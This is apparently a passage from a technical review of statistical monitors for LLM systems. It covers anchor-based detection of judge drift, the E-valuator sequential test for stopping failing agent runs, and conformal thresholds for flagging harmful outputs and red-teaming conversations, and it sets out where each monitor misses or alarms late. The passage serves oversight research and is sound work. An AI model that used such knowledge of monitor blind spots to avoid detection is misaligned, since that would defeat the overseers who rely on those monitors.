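Li's method also starts from 200 items with human scores, which Li calls anchors. Neither the items nor their human scores ever change. At every fifth position in the stream, the monitor draws one anchor at random and the current judge scores it again. A decline in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

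With all scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap is

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2,

which also lies between 0 and 1. The baseline is the average of g over all 200 anchors under the original judge. The monitor then makes two bets on each re-scored anchor, with payoffs

1 + λ(baseline − g) and 1 + λ(g − baseline).

The first makes money if the judge has become harsher, and the second if it has become more lenient. The monitor sets each stake λ from earlier gaps. If the judge is unchanged, both bets are fair. In Li's main data set the judge scores five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, so there are ten bets. Li allows a 10% false-alarm probability across the ten bets, so a bet must reach a wealth of 100 to raise an alarm.

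The baseline has no error in these experiments because Li stored one score per item and reused it. A live judge may score the same item differently from one call to the next, so its baseline would be slightly off. This error would hardly matter over 240 anchor scores, but over months of traffic it could make the bets grow on its own.

A second e-process monitors the product. A cheap judge scores every output, an expensive one scores a random 30%, and prediction-powered e-values combine the two. Li runs a separate bet for each pairing of topic and quality because the overall average can hide a decline in one topic. In one test, a version that pooled the topics never detected a mild decline at any of three sampling rates. Each bet raises an alarm only if its average score has fallen by more than 0.05.

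A harsher judge also lowers the scores of live outputs, so both processes may raise an alarm, and the product's may come first. Li therefore waits for a number of positions W, the guard window, before blaming the product:

| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither process | No change |
| Anchors alone, or anchors no later than W positions after the product alarm | Judge |
| Product alarm, with no anchor alarm by W positions later | Product |

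A wider guard window delays the verdict against the product. The probability of a false verdict against the judge still stays at or below 10%, because the bound on the anchor bets holds over the whole stream.

### Three detectors on the same anchor scores

Li tested the anchor e-process on two public data sets with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains chatbot answers, and TL;DR contains summaries of online posts. The ratings measure quality, not safety, but the monitoring problem is the same. Each stream had 1,200 outputs, which gave 240 anchor scores. The judge changed at position 300. Li ran 60 streams for each kind of change.

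Two other detectors, the rolling z-test and the Page–Hinkley test, received the same anchor scores. The Page–Hinkley test adds up how far each observation exceeds a reference mean plus a small tolerance, and raises an alarm when the sum has climbed far enough above its lowest point so far. Measuring from the lowest point has the same effect as resetting the sum to zero. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) shows that the test is mathematically equivalent to a CUSUM. Li set the Page–Hinkley threshold on 60 separate unchanged streams, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 10%.

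| Data set and detector | False alarms, judge unchanged | Detected: new judge model | Detected: stricter prompt | Detected: artificial shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| HelpSteer2, Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% | 100% |
| HelpSteer2, e-process | 3% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| TL;DR, rolling z-test | 67% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| TL;DR, Page–Hinkley | 3% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
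| TL;DR, e-process | 3% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

The z-test's respectable detection rates are very weak evidence that it can detect a change in the judge. On HelpSteer2, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the judge had changed, and the other 44 came afterwards, which gives the 73% detection rate. But 75% of unchanged streams also set off an alarm, so about 45 of the 60 alarms would have occurred without any change, including about 29 of the 44 later ones.

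Page–Hinkley stayed within its false-alarm limit on both data sets. Its 8% detection rate for the new judge model on HelpSteer2 was no higher than its false-alarm rate, so it effectively missed that change. It was also slower than the e-process to detect the larger changes, taking a median of 530 positions to detect the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2, compared with 370.

Some of this weakness may come from the settings. Franck and colleagues say that quality engineers take the reference mean from a target or a baseline period, while drift detection researchers mostly use the average of all observations so far, including those after the change. Suppose the average gap rises by d after 60 anchor scores, and the tolerance is d/2. With a fixed reference, each later score adds d/2 on average, and the sum reaches 90d by the end of the stream. A running average moves towards the new level, so the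 sum peaks at about 12d and then falls.

Li gives neither the reference mean nor the tolerance. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data-quality measures, warns that a poorly chosen tolerance can cause frequent false alarms or missed changes. The results are therefore only weak evidence against a CUSUM with a well-chosen baseline.

### Two real judge changes

The artificial shift lowered every score by 0.25 and added noise, but the other two changes came from real judges. In the first of these, which Li calls a silent version bump, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new judge is a smaller model, so this was closer to a replacement than a minor update. The switch raised the average score by 0.02 to 0.07 on eight of the nine qualities in the two data sets.

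The full system returned the verdict "judge" in all 60 HelpSteer2 runs and in 50 of 60 TL;DR runs. The 97% in the comparison probably leaves out two alarms that came before the change. The median delay was 498 positions on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR, or 100 to 111 anchor scores. The system never attributed the change to the product, but this hardly tests the guard-window rule, because the product process reacts only to falling scores and the new judge gave higher ones.

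The stricter prompt was a harder test. Li kept the same judge model but told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. Average scores fell by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR, enough to set off the product process as well. Only the judge changed in 60 runs, and in another 60 the product got worse too. The table shows how many of these 120 runs wrongly ended with the verdict "product".

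| Guard window W | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 positions | 29 | 5 |
| 150 positions | 18 | 1 |
| 300 positions | 10 | 0 |

With the widest window, the verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all 120 on TL;DR. Li's abstract gives 240 of 240 for TL;DR, but the results cover two sets of 60 runs. The anchors worked better on TL;DR because the stricter prompt changed the scores more there, so the anchor bets grew faster.

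Li also tested declines in the product alone by filling one topic with answers that the expensive judge had scored low and the cheap judge had scored high. The verdict was "product" in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 56 of 60 TL;DR runs. It was "judge" in two runs on each data set, and the remaining runs raised no alarm. For other pairings of topic and quality, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%.

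All the runs for a data set drew on the same 1,498 items and the same two real judge changes. The runs show how much the result depends on the order of the items, but two changes are too few to show how the method would handle another judge change.

### What the anchors cost

Li estimates that a call costs $0.00156 for the expensive judge and an eighth of that for the cheap one. The whole system costs about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every output, and the anchors account for 20 percentage points of this. Spending less on the anchors is risky, because a version with 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 positions detected the new judge model in only 7% of runs. Under the artificial shift, with a guard window of 50, this cheaper version attributed the change in scores to the product in 98 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs, while the full version did so in none.

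These figures leave out the human ratings. Rating 200 anchors on five qualities takes 1,000 ratings. Li could take these from the existing data set, but an operator with their own product would have to pay for them.

The operator can detect a change in the judge without human labels. Each anchor's human score is constant, so the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores moves whenever the judge's average score on the anchors moves. The operator could therefore store the original judge's scores and compare new ones with those. The operator needs human scores to decide which version of the judge is closer to human opinion.

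Comparing old and new scores of the same item also removes the variation between items, which makes small shifts easier to see. Sunkavalli did this with a paired t-test on re-scored essays. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time and gave false alarms in 4% to 6% of trials. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 essays.

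If the operator knows when the judge changed, a single test of this kind takes little effort and is probably sufficient. If the judge can change without notice, the operator has to repeat the test. If the tests were independent, running 52 weekly tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in 93% of years. Running each test at 5%/52, or about 0.1%, keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but small changes then take more essays to detect.

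### What the design cannot separate

If both alarms come within the guard window, Li's rule always gives the verdict "judge", even when the product has declined too. Half the runs with the stricter prompt were like this, and Li counts that verdict as correct for them. An operator who receives it should repair or replace the judge and then check the product again.

The verdict "product" is also broad, covering anything that lowers live scores without affecting the anchors. If users start asking harder questions, live scores may fall even though neither the chatbot nor the judge has changed.

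The anchor bets follow averages, and a judge can change while its average score barely moves. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same research proposals. The newer Gemma judge was stricter on weak proposals by 0.80 standard deviations and more lenient on strong ones by 0.43, so the overall average moved by only 0.11. The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each.

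The size of the shift also depends on the choice of anchors. On the anchors that Zhang and Yang constructed, the same Gemma judge was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations, nearly three times the shift on the wider set. They propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls before using it. The first step is to check whether the scores still vary, the second is whether the ranking has changed, and the last is the average. They set the limits for this check after seeing much of their data, but it gave a sensible diagnosis for two later pairs of judges.

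Li's anchor bets also pool all topics, so a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as programming, is harder to detect. If people's own standards shift, the frozen labels go out of date. The anchors will still correctly show that the judge's scores differ more from the labels than before, but the cause may be outdated labels rather than a change in the judge.

### Limiting false alarms within a moving window

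Besides betting, another way to handle the problem of repeated tests is to keep the repeated test and correct its cutoff, as Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026) do in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*. They look for changes in patients' behaviour in smartphone data, where too many alarms would wear out the staff who respond. Their method limits the probability of at least one false alarm within any period of a chosen length, such as 14 days.

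The cutoff is a calibrated threshold, set for a moving window instead of a whole sequence. For a 10% limit, it comes from the smallest daily p-value in each of 1,000 simulated series in which nothing changes. The simulation accounts for the overlap between one day's data and the next. The usual Bonferroni correction, which divides the 10% by the 14 tests, ignores that overlap and is stricter than necessary.

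The table gives the results for one measured quantity and a limit of 10% per 14 days.

| Daily cutoff | False alarm within 14 days | Detection of a one-sigma shift within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted 5% | 31% | 64% |
| Simulated | 11% | 45% |
| Bonferroni | 6% | 37% |

Some of the 7-day results need checking, because a stricter cutoff on the same statistic can't both reduce false alarms and detect more shifts. With the same 10% limit, the simulated cutoff gave fewer false alarms than the unadjusted one (8% compared with 18%) but detected slightly more one-sigma shifts (52% compared with 49%).

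Limiting the chance of a false alarm per window suits an operator who plans staff time by the week or month. False alarms still add up over longer periods, and a limit of 10% per 14 days would allow two or three a year. The method also assumes that normal data are stable, so slow changes may make it less reliable. When Martin and colleagues applied it to real phone data with a limit of 20% per week, it found 86 changes in 34 of 40 people, but they had no record of true changes to check these against.

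The same fix would be easy to apply to the rolling z-test in Li's comparison. Li counts Page–Hinkley's need for unchanged calibration streams as a drawback, but an operator with anchors can easily simulate thousands of them by drawing at random from the original judge's 200 stored scores. For normally distributed gaps, a window of 40 and a single quality, raising the cutoff from 1.96 to about 3 standard errors would keep the false-alarm rate near 10% over 240 scores.

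Li didn't test a z-test with a corrected cutoff, so nobody knows how many of the judge changes it would have detected. The only threshold in the comparison was uncalibrated, and the only calibrated alternative to the e-process, Page–Hinkley, also accumulates evidence. The 75% false-alarm rate is a good reason not to repeat an uncorrected test, but it doesn't show whether a calibrated threshold would have done as well as the e-process.

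## Stopping failing agent runs: a case where the sequential test beats the threshold

Sadhuka and colleagues included a calibrated threshold when they tested E-valuator, a sequential test for agents that solve maths problems and answer questions. They published the method in December 2025 and revised the paper in May 2026. After each step, a verifier scores the work so far, and E-valuator uses all the scores up to that point to decide whether to stop the agent's run.

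In these experiments, a failing run is one that ends in a wrong answer. The agent does nothing harmful in such a run, but it wastes tokens and time. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer, so a false alarm stops a run that would have succeeded.

### The ratio of two densities

E-valuator's statistic is a single likelihood ratio for the whole sequence of scores. If the scores up to step t are s₁, …, sₜ, the ratio is

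Mₜ = p(s₁, …, sₜ | failing run) / p(s₁, …, sₜ | successful run),

where p is a probability density, because a score can take any value in a range.

Each new score multiplies the ratio by that score's density in failing runs divided by its density in successful runs, both given the earlier scores. Averaging this multiplier over successful runs means weighting each possible score by its density in successful runs. That weight cancels the denominator and leaves the density in failing runs, which adds up to 1. The multiplier therefore averages 1 over successful runs however strongly the scores depend on one another, and by Ville's inequality, raising an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α.

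If the operator knows both densities, no e-process has a higher average logarithm in failing runs than their ratio. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore call the ratio log-optimal. The argument is simplest for a single score. If each payoff in a fair set is multiplied by the probability of its score in successful runs, the products add up to 1. They therefore form a probability distribution, which is in effect the bettor's guess about failing runs. The table reuses the invented score bands from the chatbot example.

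| Score | Successful runs | Failing runs | Payoff, correct guess | Wrong guess about failing runs | Payoff, wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 48% | 0.6 | 60% | 0.75 |
| Middling | 18% | 36% | 2 | 30% | 1.67 |
| Low | 2% | 16% | 8 | 10% | 5 |

In failing runs, the logarithm of the payoff averages 0.337 with the correct guess and 0.303 with the wrong one. The difference of 0.034 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of failing runs and the guessed one. This divergence is never negative, so no guess can have a higher average than the correct one.

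Fast growth is less useful when runs are short. At 0.337 per step, the ratio needs about nine steps to reach 20, the alarm level for α = 5%. Runs average 4.7 steps on HotpotQA and 2.4 on MedQA, two of the datasets in the experiments. Log-optimality does not guarantee the highest power within so few steps.

### Learning the ratio from past runs

In practice nobody knows the two densities, and estimating them directly is hard for a sequence of several scores. E-valuator avoids this with Bayes' rule, which turns the problem into one of classification:

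Mₜ = [P(failure | scores) / P(success | scores)] × [P(success) / P(failure)].

A classifier trained on labelled past runs estimates the first factor, and the overall success rate gives the second. Suppose an agent succeeds in 58% of its runs, and after three steps the classifier puts the chance of failure at 70%. The estimated ratio is (0.70/0.30) × (0.58/0.42), or about 3.2.

Sadhuka and colleagues train a separate logistic regression classifier for each step. Its log-odds are a weighted sum of the scores so far plus a constant, so the logarithm of the estimated ratio also has this form. The weights are fitted by the regression, so if the score at step two mostly repeats the score at step one, the two share the weight that one of them would have had, and the same evidence isn't counted twice.

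The method also uses the length of the run as evidence. The classifier for step six is trained only on runs that reached step six, while the overall success rate is calculated from all runs. If half of failing runs and a fifth of successful ones reach step six, the ratio at that step is 2.5 even when the scores are uninformative. A fixed threshold on the latest score does not account for how long the run has lasted.

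The training data need only one label per run, indicating whether the final answer was correct. Building a better verifier often requires labeling every step, which is much more expensive.

### Why the exact guarantee no longer holds

Ville's inequality holds only if the multiplier averages at most 1 in successful runs, and an estimated ratio may not meet this condition. Suppose the operator estimates the ratio for a low score in the table above as 12 instead of 8. The multiplier then averages 0.80 × 0.6 + 0.18 × 2 + 0.02 × 12 = 1.08. If the same error recurs at each of ten steps, the average ratio grows to about 2.2, and the limit on false alarms rises from 5% to about 11%.

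Such errors do occur. One of the baselines in the experiments, randomized Ville, raises an alarm when the estimated ratio reaches 1/α. At the end of the run, it also draws a random number Z between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if the ratio is at least Z/α. Its false-alarm rate would stay within α if the ratios were exact, but with estimated ratios it exceeded α on two datasets, MMLU-Pro and AIME. Schirmer and colleagues later found that the plain 1/α cutoff also exceeded its limit for one of their models, at target false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%.

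The plain cutoff can also be far too cautious, because Ville's inequality limits the false alarm rate even for runs that never end. On MedQA, with that rate limited to 50%, the cutoff gave false alarms on only 4.5% of successful runs.

### Setting the cutoff from successful runs

E-valuator therefore takes its cutoff from data. Sadhuka and colleagues call the result a PAC threshold, short for "probably approximately correct". The procedure has four steps:

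1. Divide the labelled runs at random into two parts, and learn the ratio from the first part.
2. For each successful run in the second part, record the largest value that the ratio reached at any step.
3. Sort these n maxima from smallest to largest.
4. Use the kth smallest as the cutoff, where k is the smallest number for which a binomial variable with n trials and probability 1 − α has at most a probability δ of being k or more.

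Let q be the level that a share α of all successful runs would exceed. The cutoff gives too many false alarms only if it lies below q, which requires at least k of the n maxima to lie below q. Each maximum does so with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so the fourth step ensures that the cutoff is too low with probability at most δ. As with any calibrated threshold, future runs must resemble the calibration runs, but the argument assumes nothing about the statistic, so it holds even if the ratio is badly estimated.

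The false-alarm rate, averaged over possible calibration sets, is then at most α + δ. In Sadhuka and colleagues' software, the operator chooses this total, and by default 90% of it goes to α and 10% to δ. For a total of 0.1, α is 0.09 and δ is 0.01.

A finite cutoff again needs enough successful runs. The calculation that gave a minimum of 59 safe sequences at the 5% levels now requires

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α) = ln 0.01 / ln 0.91 = 48.8,

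or 49 successful runs. With 48 or fewer, the software sets the cutoff to infinity and the monitor never raises an alarm. The number needed rises steeply as the limit gets stricter:

| Total limit on false alarms | α | δ | Successful runs needed to set the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 49 |
| 5% | 0.045 | 0.005 | 116 |
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.001 | 765 |

By default, half of the labelled runs are used to learn the ratio, so an agent that succeeds 58% of the time needs about 170 labelled runs for a limit of 10%.

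A monitor calibrated on the minimum number of runs is also much stricter about false alarms than it has to be. With 49 successful runs, the cutoff is the highest of the 49 maxima, and the expected false-alarm rate is 2%. With 200, eight of the maxima may lie above the cutoff, and the expected rate is 4.5%. More calibration data brings the expected rate closer to the limit and gives the monitor more power.

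### The experiments

Sadhuka and colleagues ran three agents on six datasets. Two of the agents, Aviary and OctoTools, solve problems by calling tools such as a search function. The third is Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning step by step. On three datasets, the verifier was Claude Haiku 3.5, which read the run so far and estimated its probability of success. On the other three, it was a process-reward model, a network trained to predict whether each step of a solution is correct.

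The verifiers were weak. The table gives their AUROC, averaged over steps and runs. A value of 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Task | Verifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.70 |
| MATH | Competition maths | Process-reward model | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several lookups | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.65 |
| AIME | Harder competition maths | Process-reward model | 0.62 |
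| GSM8k | School maths | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.60 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | Process-reward model | 0.59 |

They used a fifth of each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing, and repeated this with 50 random splits. Besides randomized Ville, E-valuator had three main competitors, all of which use a constant cutoff on the verifier's latest score:

- The raw verifier stops a run when the score falls below α, for instance below 0.4 for a limit of 40%.
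- The calibrated verifier first corrects the scores to match observed success rates, then applies the same cutoff.
- The PAC verifier sets its cutoff by the four-step procedure, with the raw score in place of the ratio. It is the only calibrated threshold of the three.

Sadhuka and colleagues give a small example in which a cutoff on corrected scores raises many false alarms. Suppose 99% of outputs have a score of 0.005 and 1% have a score of 0.5, and each score is the exact probability that the output is correct. Out of 100,000 outputs, 495 low-scoring and 500 high-scoring ones are correct. A cutoff of 0.01 flags 495 of these 995 correct outputs, or about half, rather than the 1% one might expect.

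Sadhuka and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction for the largest number of steps to the density ratio. It kept false alarms within the limit and was even more conservative than the 1/α cutoff.

### How much of the gap comes from the cutoff

On HotpotQA with a limit of 40%, E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs and the PAC verifier caught 36%. The raw verifier caught 84%, but it also stopped 60% of the successful runs.

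The comparison between 78% and 36% overstates E-valuator's advantage, because the two rules had different false-alarm rates. E-valuator stopped 31% of successful runs and the PAC verifier only 12%. If the scores were continuous, the expected false-alarm rate would depend only on the limit and the number of successful calibration runs, not on the statistic. The gap probably arose because Claude Haiku wrote round numbers such as 0.8 or 0.9 instead. Many runs then share the same lowest score, and the cutoff can't be raised slightly without flagging all of them. The ratio has fewer ties because it combines several scores.

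The raw verifier and the PAC verifier both apply a constant cutoff to the same score, which allows a fairer comparison. An operator who picked one of the two cutoffs at random for each run could reach any false-alarm rate between 12% and 60%. The last column of the table gives the power of this mixture at each row's false-alarm rate.

| Rule on HotpotQA | Limit | False-alarm rate | Power | Power of mixed raw cutoffs |
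|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC verifier | 40% | 12% | 36% | 36% |
| E-valuator, 1/α cutoff | 50% | 21% | 62% | 45% |
| E-valuator, PAC threshold | 40% | 31% | 78% | 55% |
| Raw verifier | 40% | 60% | 84% | 84% |

At the same false-alarm rate, E-valuator's advantage is about 23 percentage points instead of 42. This is still a large difference, and good evidence that the scores together contain information that a constant cutoff on the latest score misses. On GSM8k, MMLU-Pro and AIME, the PAC verifier's power was no higher than E-valuator's. On other data, Schirmer and colleagues found that a calibrated single threshold was competitive with E-valuator.

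Some of E-valuator's advantage may come from using a separate classifier for each step rather than from accumulating evidence. A score of 0.6 may count against a run at step five but not at step one. On MATH, many of the alarms came after the first step, when there was nothing to accumulate. A logistic regression on one score only rescales it, so these alarms are equivalent to a fixed cutoff applied only to the first step.

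Sadhuka and colleagues also tried the method on online chess games, with the chess program Stockfish as the verifier. The ratios for games White won and games White didn't win started close together and gradually moved apart. That gradual separation isn't clear evidence for accumulation either, because a late position usually reveals more about the result than an early one.

A calibrated threshold with its own cutoff for each step would separate the two effects. Schirmer and colleagues suggest such cutoffs as future work, but neither team tested them.

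### Steps and tokens saved

E-valuator also stopped failing runs sooner on most datasets. On HotpotQA with a limit of 40%, Sadhuka and colleagues report that failing runs averaged 3.2 steps under E-valuator and 4.3 under the PAC verifier. On MATH with a limit of 30%, the average was 5.5 steps, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. The exception was AIME, where the PAC verifier had the shorter average.

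Sadhuka and colleagues don't say how they count failing runs that never set off an alarm in these averages. If they count them at full length, a rule that misses many runs gets a long average even when its alarms come early. Suppose the missed runs on HotpotQA last 4.7 steps, the average for all runs there. E-valuator then stops the runs it catches after about 2.8 steps, and the PAC verifier after about 3.6. But if the missed runs last 6 steps, these figures become 2.4 and 1.3, which makes the PAC verifier faster. With missed runs counted at full length, the averages would measure how many steps failing runs use, which is what an operator pays for, but they wouldn't show which rule reacts sooner.

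Sadhuka and colleagues report that on one dataset E-valuator kept up to 90% of an agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens. Their detailed figures for MATH are slightly less favourable. Without a monitor, the agent solved 58% of the problems with 333,283 tokens. When E-valuator stopped the runs it flagged, the agent solved 50%, which is 86% of its unmonitored accuracy, with 81% of the tokens. With either the raw or the calibrated verifier, the agent needed more than 95% of the tokens to keep the same accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, the agent needed 233,324 tokens to reach 50% accuracy with E-valuator and more than 250,000 with either verifier.

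These savings look smaller when compared with skipping problems at random. An operator who skipped 19% of the MATH problems at random would use about 81% of the tokens and keep about 81% of the correct answers, while E-valuator kept 86%. The raw and calibrated verifiers did worse than random skipping, which would have needed only about 86% of the tokens to keep 86% of the correct answers. Their alarms came too late in a run to save many tokens. The token count covers what the agent generates and excludes the computation needed to score every step.

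### Calibration in practice

Sadhuka and colleagues found that a couple of hundred labelled runs were enough. On MATH, which has 5,000 runs, they varied the share used for calibration, and the false-alarm rate stayed within its limit at every size, even with 50 labelled runs. With only 50, however, the estimated ratios were noisy, and power and the false-alarm rate varied more between splits.

Staying within the limit is also less impressive with so few runs. At a success rate of 58%, half of the 50 runs would include only 14 or 15 successful ones for setting the cutoff. Under the default settings, that is too few for the monitor ever to raise an alarm at limits below about 25%.

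The operator needs new labelled runs whenever the agent, the verifier or the mix of tasks changes. These are harder to collect once the monitor is in use, because the operator can't tell whether a stopped run would have succeeded. The operator could let a random share of flagged runs finish and use those as calibration data, but this would reduce the number of tokens saved.

Limits of 30% or 40% would be unacceptable for most safety monitors, since they allow the monitor to interrupt up to that share of the good runs. They make more sense if the agent can try again. *StopLoss* (2026) describes a method for coding agents, FailFast–RestartSmart, that restarts a stopped run and offers the new attempt the edits from the old one. StopLoss itself is trained on the final outcomes of past runs and predicts failure from short windows of the agent's actions and observations.

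## Stopping unsafe answers and conversations: a case where the threshold does as well

E-valuator needs a separate classifier for every step of a run. Schirmer and colleagues tested a monitor that needs no such classifiers in a paper for a July 2026 workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their monitor uses only the verifier's latest score and stops the output when that score first falls below a constant cutoff. On most of their data, it caught about as many unsafe outputs as E-valuator, although a very similar threshold had performed worse than E-valuator in Sadhuka and colleagues' experiments.

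### Setting the cutoff

The operator calibrates this threshold using the lowest score in each labelled safe sequence. A higher cutoff λ catches more unsafe sequences but can also add false alarms, so the operator wants the highest cutoff that keeps the false-alarm rate within a target ε.

If k of the n safe calibration sequences have a score below λ, the obvious estimate of the false-alarm rate is k/n. This is slightly too low, because the operator chose the cutoff to suit these same sequences. Schirmer and colleagues correct for this with conformal risk control, which takes the highest λ for which

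(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

This is the same as adding one more safe sequence to the calibration set and assuming it sets off an alarm. With 99 safe sequences and a 10% target, k + 1 can be at most 10, so the cutoff may flag at most 9 of the 99.

The highest cutoff that flags only 9 of the 99 safe sequences is the tenth-lowest of their minimum scores. A new safe sequence sets off an alarm only if its minimum score is below this cutoff, which puts it among the ten lowest of all 100. If the sequences are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is 10/100. Ties between minimum scores can only lower this probability.

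The argument is based on ranking whole sequences, so the scores within a sequence may depend on each other in any way, and the sequences may have different lengths. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) uses the same rule to limit how often a reasoning model that can withhold an answer submits a wrong one. With 300 calibration problems and a target of 6.5%, the cutoff may let through wrong answers on at most 18 of these problems, and the expected error rate is at most 19/301, or 6.3%.

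### A limit on average, or with high confidence

The conformal rule limits the false-alarm rate only on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, so the rate for the one set the operator has can exceed the target. With 99 independent safe sequences and a 10% target, the true rate has a 46% chance of being above 10% and a 6% chance of being above 15%.

Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version, which replaces (k + 1)/(n + 1) with an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate. Suppose the operator accepts a false-alarm rate of 10%, wants 95% confidence, and uses an exact binomial bound. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of seeing 4 or fewer flagged sequences among 99 would be 2.5%, and the chance of 5 or fewer would be 6.1%. The cutoff may therefore flag at most 4 of the 99. Its false-alarm rate then averages 5%, half the accepted rate, and the monitor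 misses unsafe sequences that a looser cutoff would have caught.

High confidence also takes more data. For a 10% target, the conformal rule can set a cutoff with 9 safe sequences, but the version with 95% confidence needs 29. Gao notes that this kind of confidence statement requires independent sequences, not just exchangeable ones. One of Gao's tests, on web agents, had only 23 independent safe cases, too few to set a cutoff for a 10% limit, so the monitor abstained. The conformal rule would have allowed a cutoff that flags one of the 23, but with only the weaker guarantee.

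Both guarantees cover a single sequence. If an agent may try a task several times and reviewers review each task as a whole, the operator should therefore calibrate on the lowest score across all attempts.

### Four monitors on maths, answers and conversations

Schirmer and colleagues compared both thresholds with two versions of E-valuator. The anytime version raises an alarm when the estimated likelihood ratio reaches 1/α. The PAC version sets its cutoff for that ratio using past safe sequences.

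In the first experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a much weaker model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, solved problems from MATH, a set of competition problems that Sadhuka and colleagues also used. The verifier, a process-reward model called Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored each step of the reasoning. Another model, o3-mini, checked the solutions and labeled them correct or incorrect, so "unsafe" here means only that the solution is wrong.

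The other two data sets contain harmful text. FineHarm consists of single exchanges between a user and a model. Its verifier is a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on FineHarm's training set to judge harmfulness after each token. Anthropic's red-teaming data consist of conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies out of a model. The verifier for these conversations is Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier.

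The paper presents its results as curves, but *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate values for the conformal threshold and E-valuator at a 20% false-alarm target. The article doesn't specify which version of E-valuator it used, but it was probably the PAC version, which had the highest power of the four monitors on the red-teaming data. The last two columns give the average share of the sequence that had passed when the alarm came, counting only the unsafe sequences that each monitor caught.

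| Data | Power, threshold | Power, E-valuator | Delay, threshold | Delay, E-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red-teaming conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

All four monitors kept false alarms within their targets on FineHarm and the red-teaming data. On MATH, the anytime version of E-valuator raised more false alarms than its 5% and 10% targets allow for one of the two models, which can happen when the ratios are estimated.

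On FineHarm, the two thresholds had the highest power, but the verifier separated safe and harmful answers so well that it left little room for improvement. Schirmer and colleagues report shorter delays for the thresholds than for E-valuator on both harmful-text data sets, though at a 20% target the difference on FineHarm is too small to appear in the table.

They call the threshold "competitive", which fits the first three rows. On the red-teaming conversations, however, it caught 22 percentage points fewer of the unsafe ones than E-valuator. Stopping one conversation in five at random would catch 20% of the unsafe conversations, with a false-alarm rate of 20%. If both monitors used their full allowance of false alarms, the threshold caught only 12 points more than random stopping would, while E-valuator caught 34 points more.

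### Early alarms and missed conversations

In the red-teaming test, the threshold raised the alarm after 26% of the conversation on average, compared with 55% for E-valuator, but this shorter delay may not make up for its low power. The average includes only the conversations each monitor caught, so it can favour a monitor that catches only the obvious cases. Random stopping has the best possible delay by this measure, because it ends every conversation it "catches" before the first word.

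Counting missed sequences at their full length, as Itkin does in one of the two averages, avoids this problem. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) counts misses this way in tests of watermark detectors, which look for a hidden statistical pattern in generated text. The detectors monitor 700 tokens of each text, and a watermarked text they miss counts as a delay of 701 tokens.

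Applied to the red-teaming figures, the same method gives

threshold: 0.32 × 26% + 0.68 × 100% = 76%

E-valuator: 0.54 × 55% + 0.46 × 100% = 76%.

On average, users would therefore have seen the same share of an unsafe conversation with either monitor. Stopping one conversation in five at random before it began would have let them see 80% on average, so neither monitor reduced exposure by much. The threshold still does slightly better on MATH, at 48% against 52% for Mistral's solutions and 55% against 61% for Claude's.

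The two monitors can have equal averages and still react at different speeds to the same conversation. Suppose E-valuator had also caught the 32% that the threshold caught, and had also done so after 26% of each conversation. It would then have caught its other 22% after 97% of the conversation, on average. So either E-valuator was slower on the obvious cases, or it caught most of the difficult ones at the very end.

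An operator choosing between E-valuator and the threshold would need to know when the harm occurs. If the harmful reply usually comes last, an alarm after 55% of the conversation is early enough, and E-valuator prevents far more harm. If the first reply is already harmful, a late alarm achieves little, and the threshold may be preferable despite its misses.

Neither Schirmer and colleagues nor Sadhuka and colleagues can settle this, because both gave each sequence a single label without marking a change point. An alarm in the harmless opening of a conversation counts as a correct detection if the conversation later turns harmful, even if the low score that caused it was a mistake. Some of the early alarms may be errors of this kind, because a monitor that allows false alarms on up to 20% of safe conversations will also raise some on the safe parts of unsafe ones.

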